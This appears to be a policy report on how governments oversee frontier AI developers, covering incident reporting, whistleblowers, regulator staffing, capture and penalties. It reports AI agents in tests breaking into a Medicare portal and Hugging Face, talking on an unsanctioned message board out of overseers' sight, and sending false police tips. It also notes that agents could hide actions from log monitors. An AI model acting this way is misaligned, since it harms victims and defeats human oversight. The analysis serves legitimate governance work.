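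The 29 days mattered even though the data was harmless, because OpenAI's agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took it offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI documented the incident. A reporting law should therefore require the developer to warn the victim as well as the regulator.

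Faster notice from OpenAI would have removed only part of the delay. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw after five days and marked the incident as "low" impact. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to understand why an agent hacking a government site mattered, heard on the same day as the prime minister's office. Governments can also have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet. By the time the institute heard, the agency's security chief was planning to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

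The Australian government commissioned a Rapid Review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and hacking by agents (Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of encouraging reports, including reports of near misses. The review creates no duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), although the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies (CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*).

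The government plans to create the reporting duty through its AI Standards, but Piper Alderman notes that it has not yet defined a reportable incident or said how "rapidly" a company must report one. A definition based on harm could exclude the incident that prompted the law.

A short reporting deadline seems practical. OpenAI told the Australian parliament that it now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this let it notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. It also said it would support mandatory reporting.

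### Hugging Face knew first

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face found out before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and, according to the cybersecurity firm Clearwater (2026), described it as the work of an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own.

If OpenAI had to report the attack, its deadline was 23 July under a 72-hour rule, 25 July under the EU's five-day rule and 4 August under California's rule. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly within days of 20 July, but a public statement isn't a formal report. It is uncertain whether California required one. According to Aptible's *Agentic AI security*, Hugging Face said that the only customer records the agents read were technical data tied to search queries, so California's harm-based reporting categories probably don't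 apply. The fourth category might apply if the agents' unsanctioned message board counts as deceiving OpenAI, but they may just have been talking where nobody was looking. The EU has a stronger claim to a report, though it is disputed whether its law covers testing.

Regulators should make it easy for victims to report as well, because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does. A victim usually can't tell whose model was involved, but an official who received Hugging Face's report on 16 July could have asked every large developer to search its logs for Hugging Face's name, which might have identified the source sooner.

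### Incidents the developer has missed

Deadlines for reporting an incident normally run from when the company discovers it, so a company that doesn't look for incidents never has to report any. Suppose one developer searches its logs every week and reports ten incidents a year, while its rival doesn't search and reports none. A regulator that judged them by the number of reports would investigate the developer that searches instead of the one that doesn't.

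Even a company that searches for incidents can be slow to find them. Anthropic began a "large-scale retrospective review" only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and found that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In the same month, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The company might have complied with a 72-hour reporting rule even though about two months had passed since the event.

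Infobae reports that Anthropic also told the Australian parliament it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites. That is reassuring if the search was done well, but Australian officials have no obvious way to check.

A regulator could estimate how many incidents a company is missing by ordering two separate searches of the same logs. Suppose the company finds 40 incidents and an outside team finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The outside team found half of the company's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total near 60. The two searches together found 50, so they missed about 10. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for everyone to find, for instance because a model hid what it was doing.

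The law could also require developers to keep complete logs and search them regularly. It could count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have found the incident. The federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, but companies don't have to follow it.

### Too many reports

A broader trigger would catch more warnings but could produce more reports than officials can read. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of billions of training and test runs. If odd behaviour occurred in one run out of 100,000 and companies had to report every case, a billion runs would produce 10,000 reports. At half a day each, 20 officials would need a year to read them.

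Short deadlines make over-reporting worse, because a company that isn't sure will report to be safe. In 2018, a few months after European data protection law introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, Britain's privacy regulator was getting around 500 calls a week about them. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that they didn't need to report.

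The obvious remedy is separate rules for urgent and minor events. A developer could have 72 hours to report any incident in which its model got into someone else's systems or escaped its controls, and could report the rest in a monthly summary. The first report should be short, since the developer is unlikely to know the cause within three days. Officials would then receive the Medicare incident separately from the thousands of failed tests.

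### Near misses and self-incrimination

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

Frontier AI has similar close calls. Since May, OpenAI's agents had been using message boards like the one in the Hugging Face attack. If the company had noticed and reported this, other developers could have checked their own test environments before July. The federal guidance covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. According to Hoefer, the research group GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses too.

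Companies have a good reason to keep incident reports vague. A candid report explains what failed and when engineers knew, which is also what a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer wants to prove. In the United States, companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so legislators can demand the facts. EU law also lets the Commission demand facts and documents, but a company doesn't have to admit that it broke the law. Neither rule gives engineers much reason to write frankly.

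American aviation dealt with this by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect the reports. Since 1976, pilots have sent NASA accounts of their mistakes, and it removes the names and circulates the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents don't qualify. AI developers couldn't get the same anonymity, because there are so few of them that rivals and officials would often guess whose model was involved.

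Australia is considering limited-use protection instead, which restricts what the government can do with a report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the final report of the country's parliamentary committee on AI. Under the proposal, regulators couldn't use information from certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, but they could investigate independently and penalise the company on other evidence. The government's November announcement didn't mention this protection, though it had accepted the Rapid Review's recommendation to explore something similar.

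It is harder to decide whether to protect evidence that officials find because of the report. Suppose a company reports that its agent entered a hospital's network and that a manager waited a month before telling anyone. The protection does little for the company if investigators can then demand the manager's emails, but if they can't, a company could escape punishment for almost anything by confessing first. A reasonable compromise would protect the report itself but not the records behind it, and only if the company reported on time. Near misses could have stronger protection, since they have no victims who need compensation.

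### Questions from Brussels

A regulator that can demand information doesn't have to wait for a company to decide that something is reportable. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions covered how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers in November.

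That month it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

Virkkunen explained why to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission didn't have an overall picture. The companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). It is a poor sign that the regulator with the strongest powers over frontier AI learned of incidents this way, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, since some cases may not have met the definition of a serious incident.

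Information requests are useful for building an overall picture of the industry because a regulator can send every company the same questions. They are less useful for finding unknown problems, since an official has to know roughly what to ask. In July, for example, nobody would have asked OpenAI whether an agent had visited a Medicare statistics portal. A company can also answer narrowly, as California alleges OpenAI did in response to the state's subpoenas.

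### Inspection and access to models

Officials depend less on a company's answers when they can examine its model themselves. The AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents a company supplies are insufficient, and can demand the source code as well as access through an API. This would help it learn whether a model can hack or deceive. It would be less useful for establishing what an agent has already done, because that evidence is in the company's logs and staff messages.

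Britain arguably has the best government testers, but they have no legal right to access models, and incident reporting is not compulsory. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed both problems among ten gaps in the country's rules. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the AI Security Institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents.

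The Australian committee wants independent experts inside the leading companies to report incidents as well as safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An expert with an employee's access to OpenAI's security team might have learned of the Medicare incident around 12 August. But Australia has limited leverage over companies that train their models abroad. The committee proposed making early access for security agencies a condition of training in Australia, which a company can avoid by training in another country. It also suggested that companies abroad could meet the evaluation requirements through the network of government AI safety institutes, which is more realistic, provided that the institute in the company's home country has the necessary access and is willing to share what it finds.

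### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company has noticed and decided not to report. In 2024, journalists found that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from those terms.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while training a model might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

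An OpenAI security employee who wanted to warn Australia in August would probably have had little protection under SB 53. The Medicare access wasn't catastrophic, and keeping it quiet probably didn't violate the Act. The Act also doesn't protect reports to a foreign government, only those to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Legislators could fix this by protecting any worker, including a contractor, who reports a serious incident to the authority responsible for the victim.

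EU protection is broader in some ways. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and since August it has covered reports of AI Act violations. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These channels are useful only if people with first-hand knowledge use them, but most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers work in the United States.

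Legal protection may not be enough to get people with a lot to lose to report. A researcher with $5 million in unvested shares and a 20% chance of losing them faces an expected loss of $1 million, before any compensation a court might eventually award. The US Securities and Exchange Commission deals with this by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar scheme would need bigger fines than the states now impose. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, so even a 30% share would be $300,000.

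## Whether regulators have the staff and expertise

To enforce a frontier AI law, a regulator needs legal authority to demand evidence and order changes, enough staff to deal with several companies at once, and the technical skill to judge what the companies tell it. It also needs the independence to act on its findings even if a company or a president objects. A regulator can have some of these without the others. Britain's AI Security Institute has excellent testers but can't give companies orders, while the EU's AI Office can order a model off the market but has far fewer people to examine it.

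| Body | Power over frontier developers | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, safety unit | Demands information and model access, orders changes, imposes fines | About 36 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | None | Less than a third of the British institute's | $10 million a year, plus a loan |
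| New York's DIGIT office | Registers developers and oversees compliance | Unknown | Unknown |
| New York attorney general's ASSET unit | Investigates and sues | Unknown | Unknown |
| Binghamton research centre, New York | None of its own | Unknown | $55 million in donations and capital |
| Australia's future regulator | No draft law yet | Unknown | Unknown |

### The EU AI Office

Counts of the staff in the EU's safety unit, known as A3, differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 in July. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, gave 37, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times figure of about 40 in the autumn. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) said the AI Office was adding 38 people,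 which would have doubled the unit if they had all joined it. Since the later count was still about 40, the 38 were probably the unit's entire staff.

The whole AI Office employs about 145 people, but supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The Office also has plenty of other work. For example, it has sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

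A hypothetical example shows how quickly 36 people could run out of time. Suppose 24 of them are technical staff who each work 45 weeks a year, for a total of 1,080 weeks of work. If a thorough evaluation takes six people eight weeks, or 48 weeks of work, the unit could finish 22 a year and do nothing else. Ten companies that each released three models a year would need 30 evaluations.

The unit doesn't have to test every model, because the EU AI Act makes companies do their own testing and lets the Commission appoint outside experts. But its officials must know enough to recognise a poor test. The unit has had trouble recruiting such people, partly because AI companies pay more than the EU's fixed salaries. It also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing to enforce the Act. In January the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has a doctorate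 in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy. According to tportal, he has no direct background in AI safety. That matters less than the long vacancy, since a manager who knows the Commission well may be what the unit needs in a legal fight with OpenAI.

With so few people, the AI Office also has to choose which risks to neglect. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Dagens PS that it shouldn't spend all its enforcement effort on hacking and loss of control just because they make headlines. The law does cover more than those two risks. But if the office can only do a few things well this year, starting with agents that break into other companies' computers seems reasonable.

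### Testing institutes in London and Washington

The British institute tests models that companies choose to give it. In May its testers got around the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

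Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The government announced another £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Much of the money goes on computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a UK institute's warning that cheap tests can make a model look worse at hacking than it is. An AI agent often succeeds at a task if it can keep trying for longer, which takes more computing power. So a regulator that stopped its test after spending $1,000 on computing might clear a model that a criminal gang could use to break into a bank by spending $50,000.

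The American centre's $10 million appropriation hasn't changed in three years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that a loan had brought this year's total to about $15 million, roughly a sixth of the British institute's budget.

Transformer described the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, but he has since left the centre. Its leadership has been even less stable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days, reportedly when it realised he had worked for Anthropic (MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been interim (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind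 Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, took over as acting director.

The government also ignored much of what the centre knew. The centre had apparently tested the technology only days before officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the summer. But Transformer reports that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between White House aides, the treasury secretary and business leaders. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

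Transformer also points out that safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable mention several flaws that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. This suggests the British testers are more effective, though the Americans may have reported flaws privately.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. The same month, CNA relayed a report that the administration would move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House, where they would answer to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor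 coordination with the Commerce Department.

The move makes some sense, because testers' results are harder to ignore when they work closer to the people who decide. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that some people expect it to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and presidential discretion. Testers in the White House would find it harder to publish a result that embarrassed the president or a company he favoured. They also wouldn't gain any legal power over developers, which only Congress can grant.

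### New York and Australia

New York has divided the work of regulating frontier AI among three bodies. DIGIT, a new state office, runs the registration system and oversees large developers. The Binghamton centre will evaluate models and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The attorney general's ASSET unit, announced on 17 November, will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will also provide technical expertise for the office's other investigations and work on privacy, scams and online safety.

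The division is good in principle, since the people who judge a model's danger won't also prosecute its developer, but whether it works will depend on hiring. Some of the Binghamton centre's $55 million may not be available for salaries. The Paypers describes it as a mixture of donations and capital, and capital usually pays for buildings and equipment. The total is more than five years of the federal centre's appropriation, but even if the Binghamton centre could invest all of it and spend 5% a year, it would have $2.75 million annually, enough for 11 specialists at $250,000 each.

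Nobody can yet say how many people will enforce Australia's AI Standards. The country's AI Safety Institute is an obvious source of expertise, but the government set it up with only about A$30 million.

### What the FRONTIER Act asks of one official

The FRONTIER Act would leave most federal oversight to its Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House of Representatives text creates the post in a single definition. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the official would have to:

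- set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks;
- write rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest;
- decide how IVOs apply for a licence, and what justifies granting or revoking one;
- create procedures for expert panels to advise on those licences;
- set minimum requirements for IVO assessments, and say when an IVO must take corrective action or lose its licence;
- establish a secure way to receive reports and protect trade secrets;
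- define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new disclosures.

The official would have to follow the ordinary federal procedure of publishing draft rules, inviting comments and responding to the important ones. Comment periods commonly last 30 to 60 days. Under a long-standing executive order, the White House can also take up to 90 days to review a significant rule before the agency proposes it, and up to 90 more before the agency makes it final. Two full reviews would use up all 180 days, leaving no time to write the rule or consider comments.

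The office would also have no staff on its first day. Hiring for sensitive government work is slow, even for an existing agency. In September the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 recruits waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The June draft dealt with this problem better. It would have given the oversight work to the existing testing centre, authorised $100 million a year for it for three years, and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The July bill has neither the authorisation nor the hiring powers, and it allows only very limited fees, so the commerce secretary would have to find money elsewhere in the department. If the secretary gave the Under Secretary the testing centre's entire $10 million,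 it would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, told a July hearing the testing centre would need close to $100 million a year. His separate bill to put the centre into law provides $20 million. According to Transformer, a House rule stopped the committee from going higher.

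The appointment process could also make the Under Secretary less independent. The commerce secretary alone would choose the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates and the Senate approves the department's other under secretaries. Skipping the Senate would save months, but the person judging developers' frameworks would owe the job to one politician. Congress could instead require Senate approval and let the testing centre write temporary rules until the Under Secretary is confirmed, perhaps by adapting the EU's Code of Practice.

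### A regulator that industry pays for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an example of a regulator with adequate capacity. In 2024 it had around 2,800 staff and a budget of roughly $950 million to oversee 94 power reactors and other users of nuclear material. By law it recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Owners pay more than $5 million a year per reactor, plus an hourly charge when NRC staff review their applications. Inspectors work full-time at every plant and normally have to move after seven years so that they don't grow too close to its managers.

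Yet the NRC has made serious mistakes even when it had the powers, engineers and money to act. In 2001 its staff suspected that reactors like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio had dangerous cracks, and they drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC agreed to a delay of several weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in its steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

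Frontier developers could afford similar fees. If six companies shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. That would be about 1% of revenue for a company that only just qualified as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies. But losing one of six payers would remove a sixth of the regulator's income, while losing one reactor would barely affect the NRC's. A law should therefore fix the regulator's total budget and divide it among the companies that qualify.

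Funding a regulator through fees doesn't guarantee its independence from politicians. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still needs Congress to approve its spending, and in June 2025 President Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

### Finding people and saving their time

Even a regulator with $100 million would struggle to match private pay. The British institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to basic salaries and has advertised research scientist posts at £85,000 to £135,000 (AISI), or about $113,000 to $180,000. An experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times as much. Matching the pay of 100 specialists who could each earn $800,000 elsewhere would cost $80 million a year, compared with $25 million if they were paid $250,000 each.

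The British institute's record suggests that government can attract good people without matching private-sector pay, if it offers enough money to live comfortably, interesting work and early access to unreleased models. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, took the job instead of one in San Francisco. Security vetting is a hiring problem that pay can't solve. The institute's highest level of vetting usually requires ten years' residence in Britain, which would keep a newly arrived American away from the most secret intelligence.

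Kratsios told the July hearing that he wanted talented people to serve short "tours of duty" in government. The government can hire quickly, and its Tech Force programme recruited nearly 500 private-sector engineers in less than a year, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. But someone who comes for two years, waits four months for clearance and spends two more learning the job has only 18 months left for full work. A specialist on loan from OpenAI would also have a conflict of interest when judging OpenAI's models, because they would later return to the company.

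The same MeriTalk report shows that capacity is easier to lose than to rebuild. CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November than in January 2025. The White House has waived hiring limits and expects to add more than 400 people in the coming months, which might still leave the agency hundreds short.

**Shared testing.** New York or Australia could save millions by using the British institute's results instead of repeating its tests. But developers give the institute access to their models partly because it can't punish them. If it passed everything it learned to the EU's AI Office, which can punish them, OpenAI might stop sharing its models. Governments could agree that the institute will share its testing methods freely but share a company's results only if they reveal a serious danger. Regulators would then still need their own testers, but fewer.

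**Licensed auditors.** Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would take over much of the technical work, but the Under Secretary would have to judge their plans before licensing them. An official who can't design a good test of a model's hacking ability will have trouble recognising one in an application. The government would therefore need fewer experts, but they would have to be just as good.

A regulator could use AI to read the enormous logs that agents produce. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that checking an agent's final answer isn't enough, because an agent can finish its task and still make a huge mistake along the way. If 10 of 10,000 logs contained serious misbehaviour, and an AI tool flagged nine of those and 1% of the harmless ones, officials would have about 109 logs to read instead of 10,000.

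Officials who read only the logs that an AI model flags could miss what might be the worst case, because an agent that hides its actions from its developer may also hide them from the model reading the logs. Officials should therefore also read some unflagged logs, chosen at random. They should not rely on a model from the company they are investigating, which could withdraw access or might have trained the model to overlook the problem they are investigating.

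Britain already depends on AI developers for some of its computing. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a good deal for a research laboratory, but a regulator that relied on the companies it oversees for computing would hesitate to anger them.

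### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because officials may hope for a job with a company, depend on it for information, or spend so much time with its engineers that they start to see problems as the engineers do.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mostly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

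The study records what experts believed before any US state had a frontier AI law, and it can't show how often the influence worked. Congress's failure to pass a law is consistent with their worry, but it could also be explained more simply by disagreement between the two parties. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for mandatory federal rules, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money. A captured regulator could now look well funded and busy while enforcing only practices the largest companies already follow.

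Former industry staff are the hardest case, because they might be lenient toward their old employers, but regulators need their inside knowledge as much as nonprofit evaluators do. Jade Leung, the British institute's technology chief, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and some of her colleagues held senior jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute still keeps finding flaws in those companies' models, which is decent evidence that a background in industry doesn't make testers lenient.

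Research on other regulators suggests that officials' future jobs affect their decisions more than their past jobs do, but studies conflict on whether this makes them more lenient or tougher. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners approved significantly more applications from firms that later hired them. But in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for firms defending the accused had generally been tougher, perhaps because law firms want to hire lawyers who have won difficult cases.

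AI testers' incentives seem closer to those of patent examiners than those of SEC lawyers. An SEC lawyer can impress a law firm by beating its clients, but a tester's most likely future employers are the few companies whose models they test. A harsh report on OpenAI might impress Anthropic's safety team, but a harsh report on Anthropic might put the team off hiring the tester.

The White House removed Burns, who had industry experience. Removing everyone with such experience would protect a regulator against one kind of influence, but it would also lose most of its expertise. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, so concern about capture may have had little to do with it. A regulator could keep more of its expertise by instead limiting its staff's shareholdings and later jobs, as Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors. It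 could also keep new staff from working on their former employer's models for two years.

A regulator could also pay departing testers to wait a year before joining a developer they had tested. If 15 of its 100 testers left each year and each received $200,000, this would cost $3 million, or 3% of a $100 million budget.

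## Penalties, emergency orders and liability

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

chance of paying the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $200 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing a model early. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 13% (200 ÷ 1,500). A $100 million fine would not deter it even if the regulator caught it every time.

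### Fines under each law

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | What would outweigh a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A 13% chance of the full fine |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | More than 200 violations, all punished |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Nothing, for a first violation |
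| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | One violation lasting over 200 days, if punishment is certain |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 per day | About 55 years |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | One violation lasting over 20 days, if punishment is certain |

The EU's maximum fine is the only one in the table that grows with the company. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, a record under EU data protection law but only a little over a quarter of what the law allowed. A quarter of the AI Act's maximum would be $375 million for the imagined developer, and the chance of paying it would have to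 exceed 53% to deter it.

The state fines are too small to influence a company of this size, but older laws can lead to larger penalties. California's unfair competition law, which the state used to sue OpenAI in November, allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, mostly because the company had sent out so many misleading materials. Counting violations works better against deception, which can reach many people, than against a break-in with a single victim.

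Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine depends on how long the violation lasts. A developer that never publishes a safety framework breaks the law every day until it does. It is less clear whether a developer that skips a test before release commits one violation that day or a new one every day the model stays on sale. After a year, the maximum fine would be $1 million under the first reading and $365 million under the second. Congress could remove the doubt by tying the fine to revenue, as the EU does.

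The US attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to comply. This may be the more useful power, because a company that ignores an injunction risks escalating penalties for contempt of court.

### What the calculation leaves out

A company that breaks the law can also lose customers, staff and investors. This matters to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which have been preparing to sell shares to the public. But bad publicity is an unreliable penalty. In July 2019, when news broke that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating a privacy agreement with the government, its share price rose, presumably because investors had feared something worse.

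Penalties for individuals avoid some of this problem, since an executive can't treat prison as a business expense. Ro Khanna's planned bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. But engineers who fear prosecution may stop writing down their doubts.

The calculation also includes only the fine and the company's gain, not the harm to everyone else. If skipping the test adds a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident, the expected harm is $1 billion, five times the gain. A fine high enough to deter nine developers out of ten would still not stop one that misjudged its chances or was desperate to catch up, and fining it afterwards would not undo the accident. Regulators therefore need powers they can use before any harm occurs.

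### From a warning to removal from the market

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes how a regulator can combine mild and severe powers in a pyramid of enforcement. Officials start at the bottom, where most cases should end, by persuading and advising. If a company doesn't cooperate, they move up to warnings, then fines, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. When it starts to comply, they move back down.

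They reason that most companies will fix a problem when someone points it out, and that punishing them immediately makes them defensive and secretive. But persuasion works only if the company believes the regulator could escalate to the most severe sanctions. A regulator whose only severe power is a total shutdown has less influence than it seems to, because companies know it will hardly ever use that power.

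The EU AI Act gives the AI Office a sequence of this kind:

1. Request documents and information.
2. Evaluate the model, directly or through appointed experts.
3. Discuss the problem with the company, which can offer binding commitments.
4. Require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a systemic risk.
5. Restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The AI Office can also impose fines, for instance if a company withholds information or ignores a required change. In November it was still at the first step with OpenAI and Anthropic. That is reasonable four months after it gained its powers, but it would be a bad sign if it were still at that step a year from now.

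The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. But it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and later paid $5 billion for violating it. In September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. If the investigation follows the usual route, it may lead to binding promises before any fine.

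Gradual escalation works poorly when danger is imminent. If a model is helping someone make a virus, a regulator shouldn't have to send a warning letter before acting.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

An emergency order lets a government suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue one when a developer's training, release or internal use of a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets out the procedure:

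1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of the risk and serves a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
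3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons.
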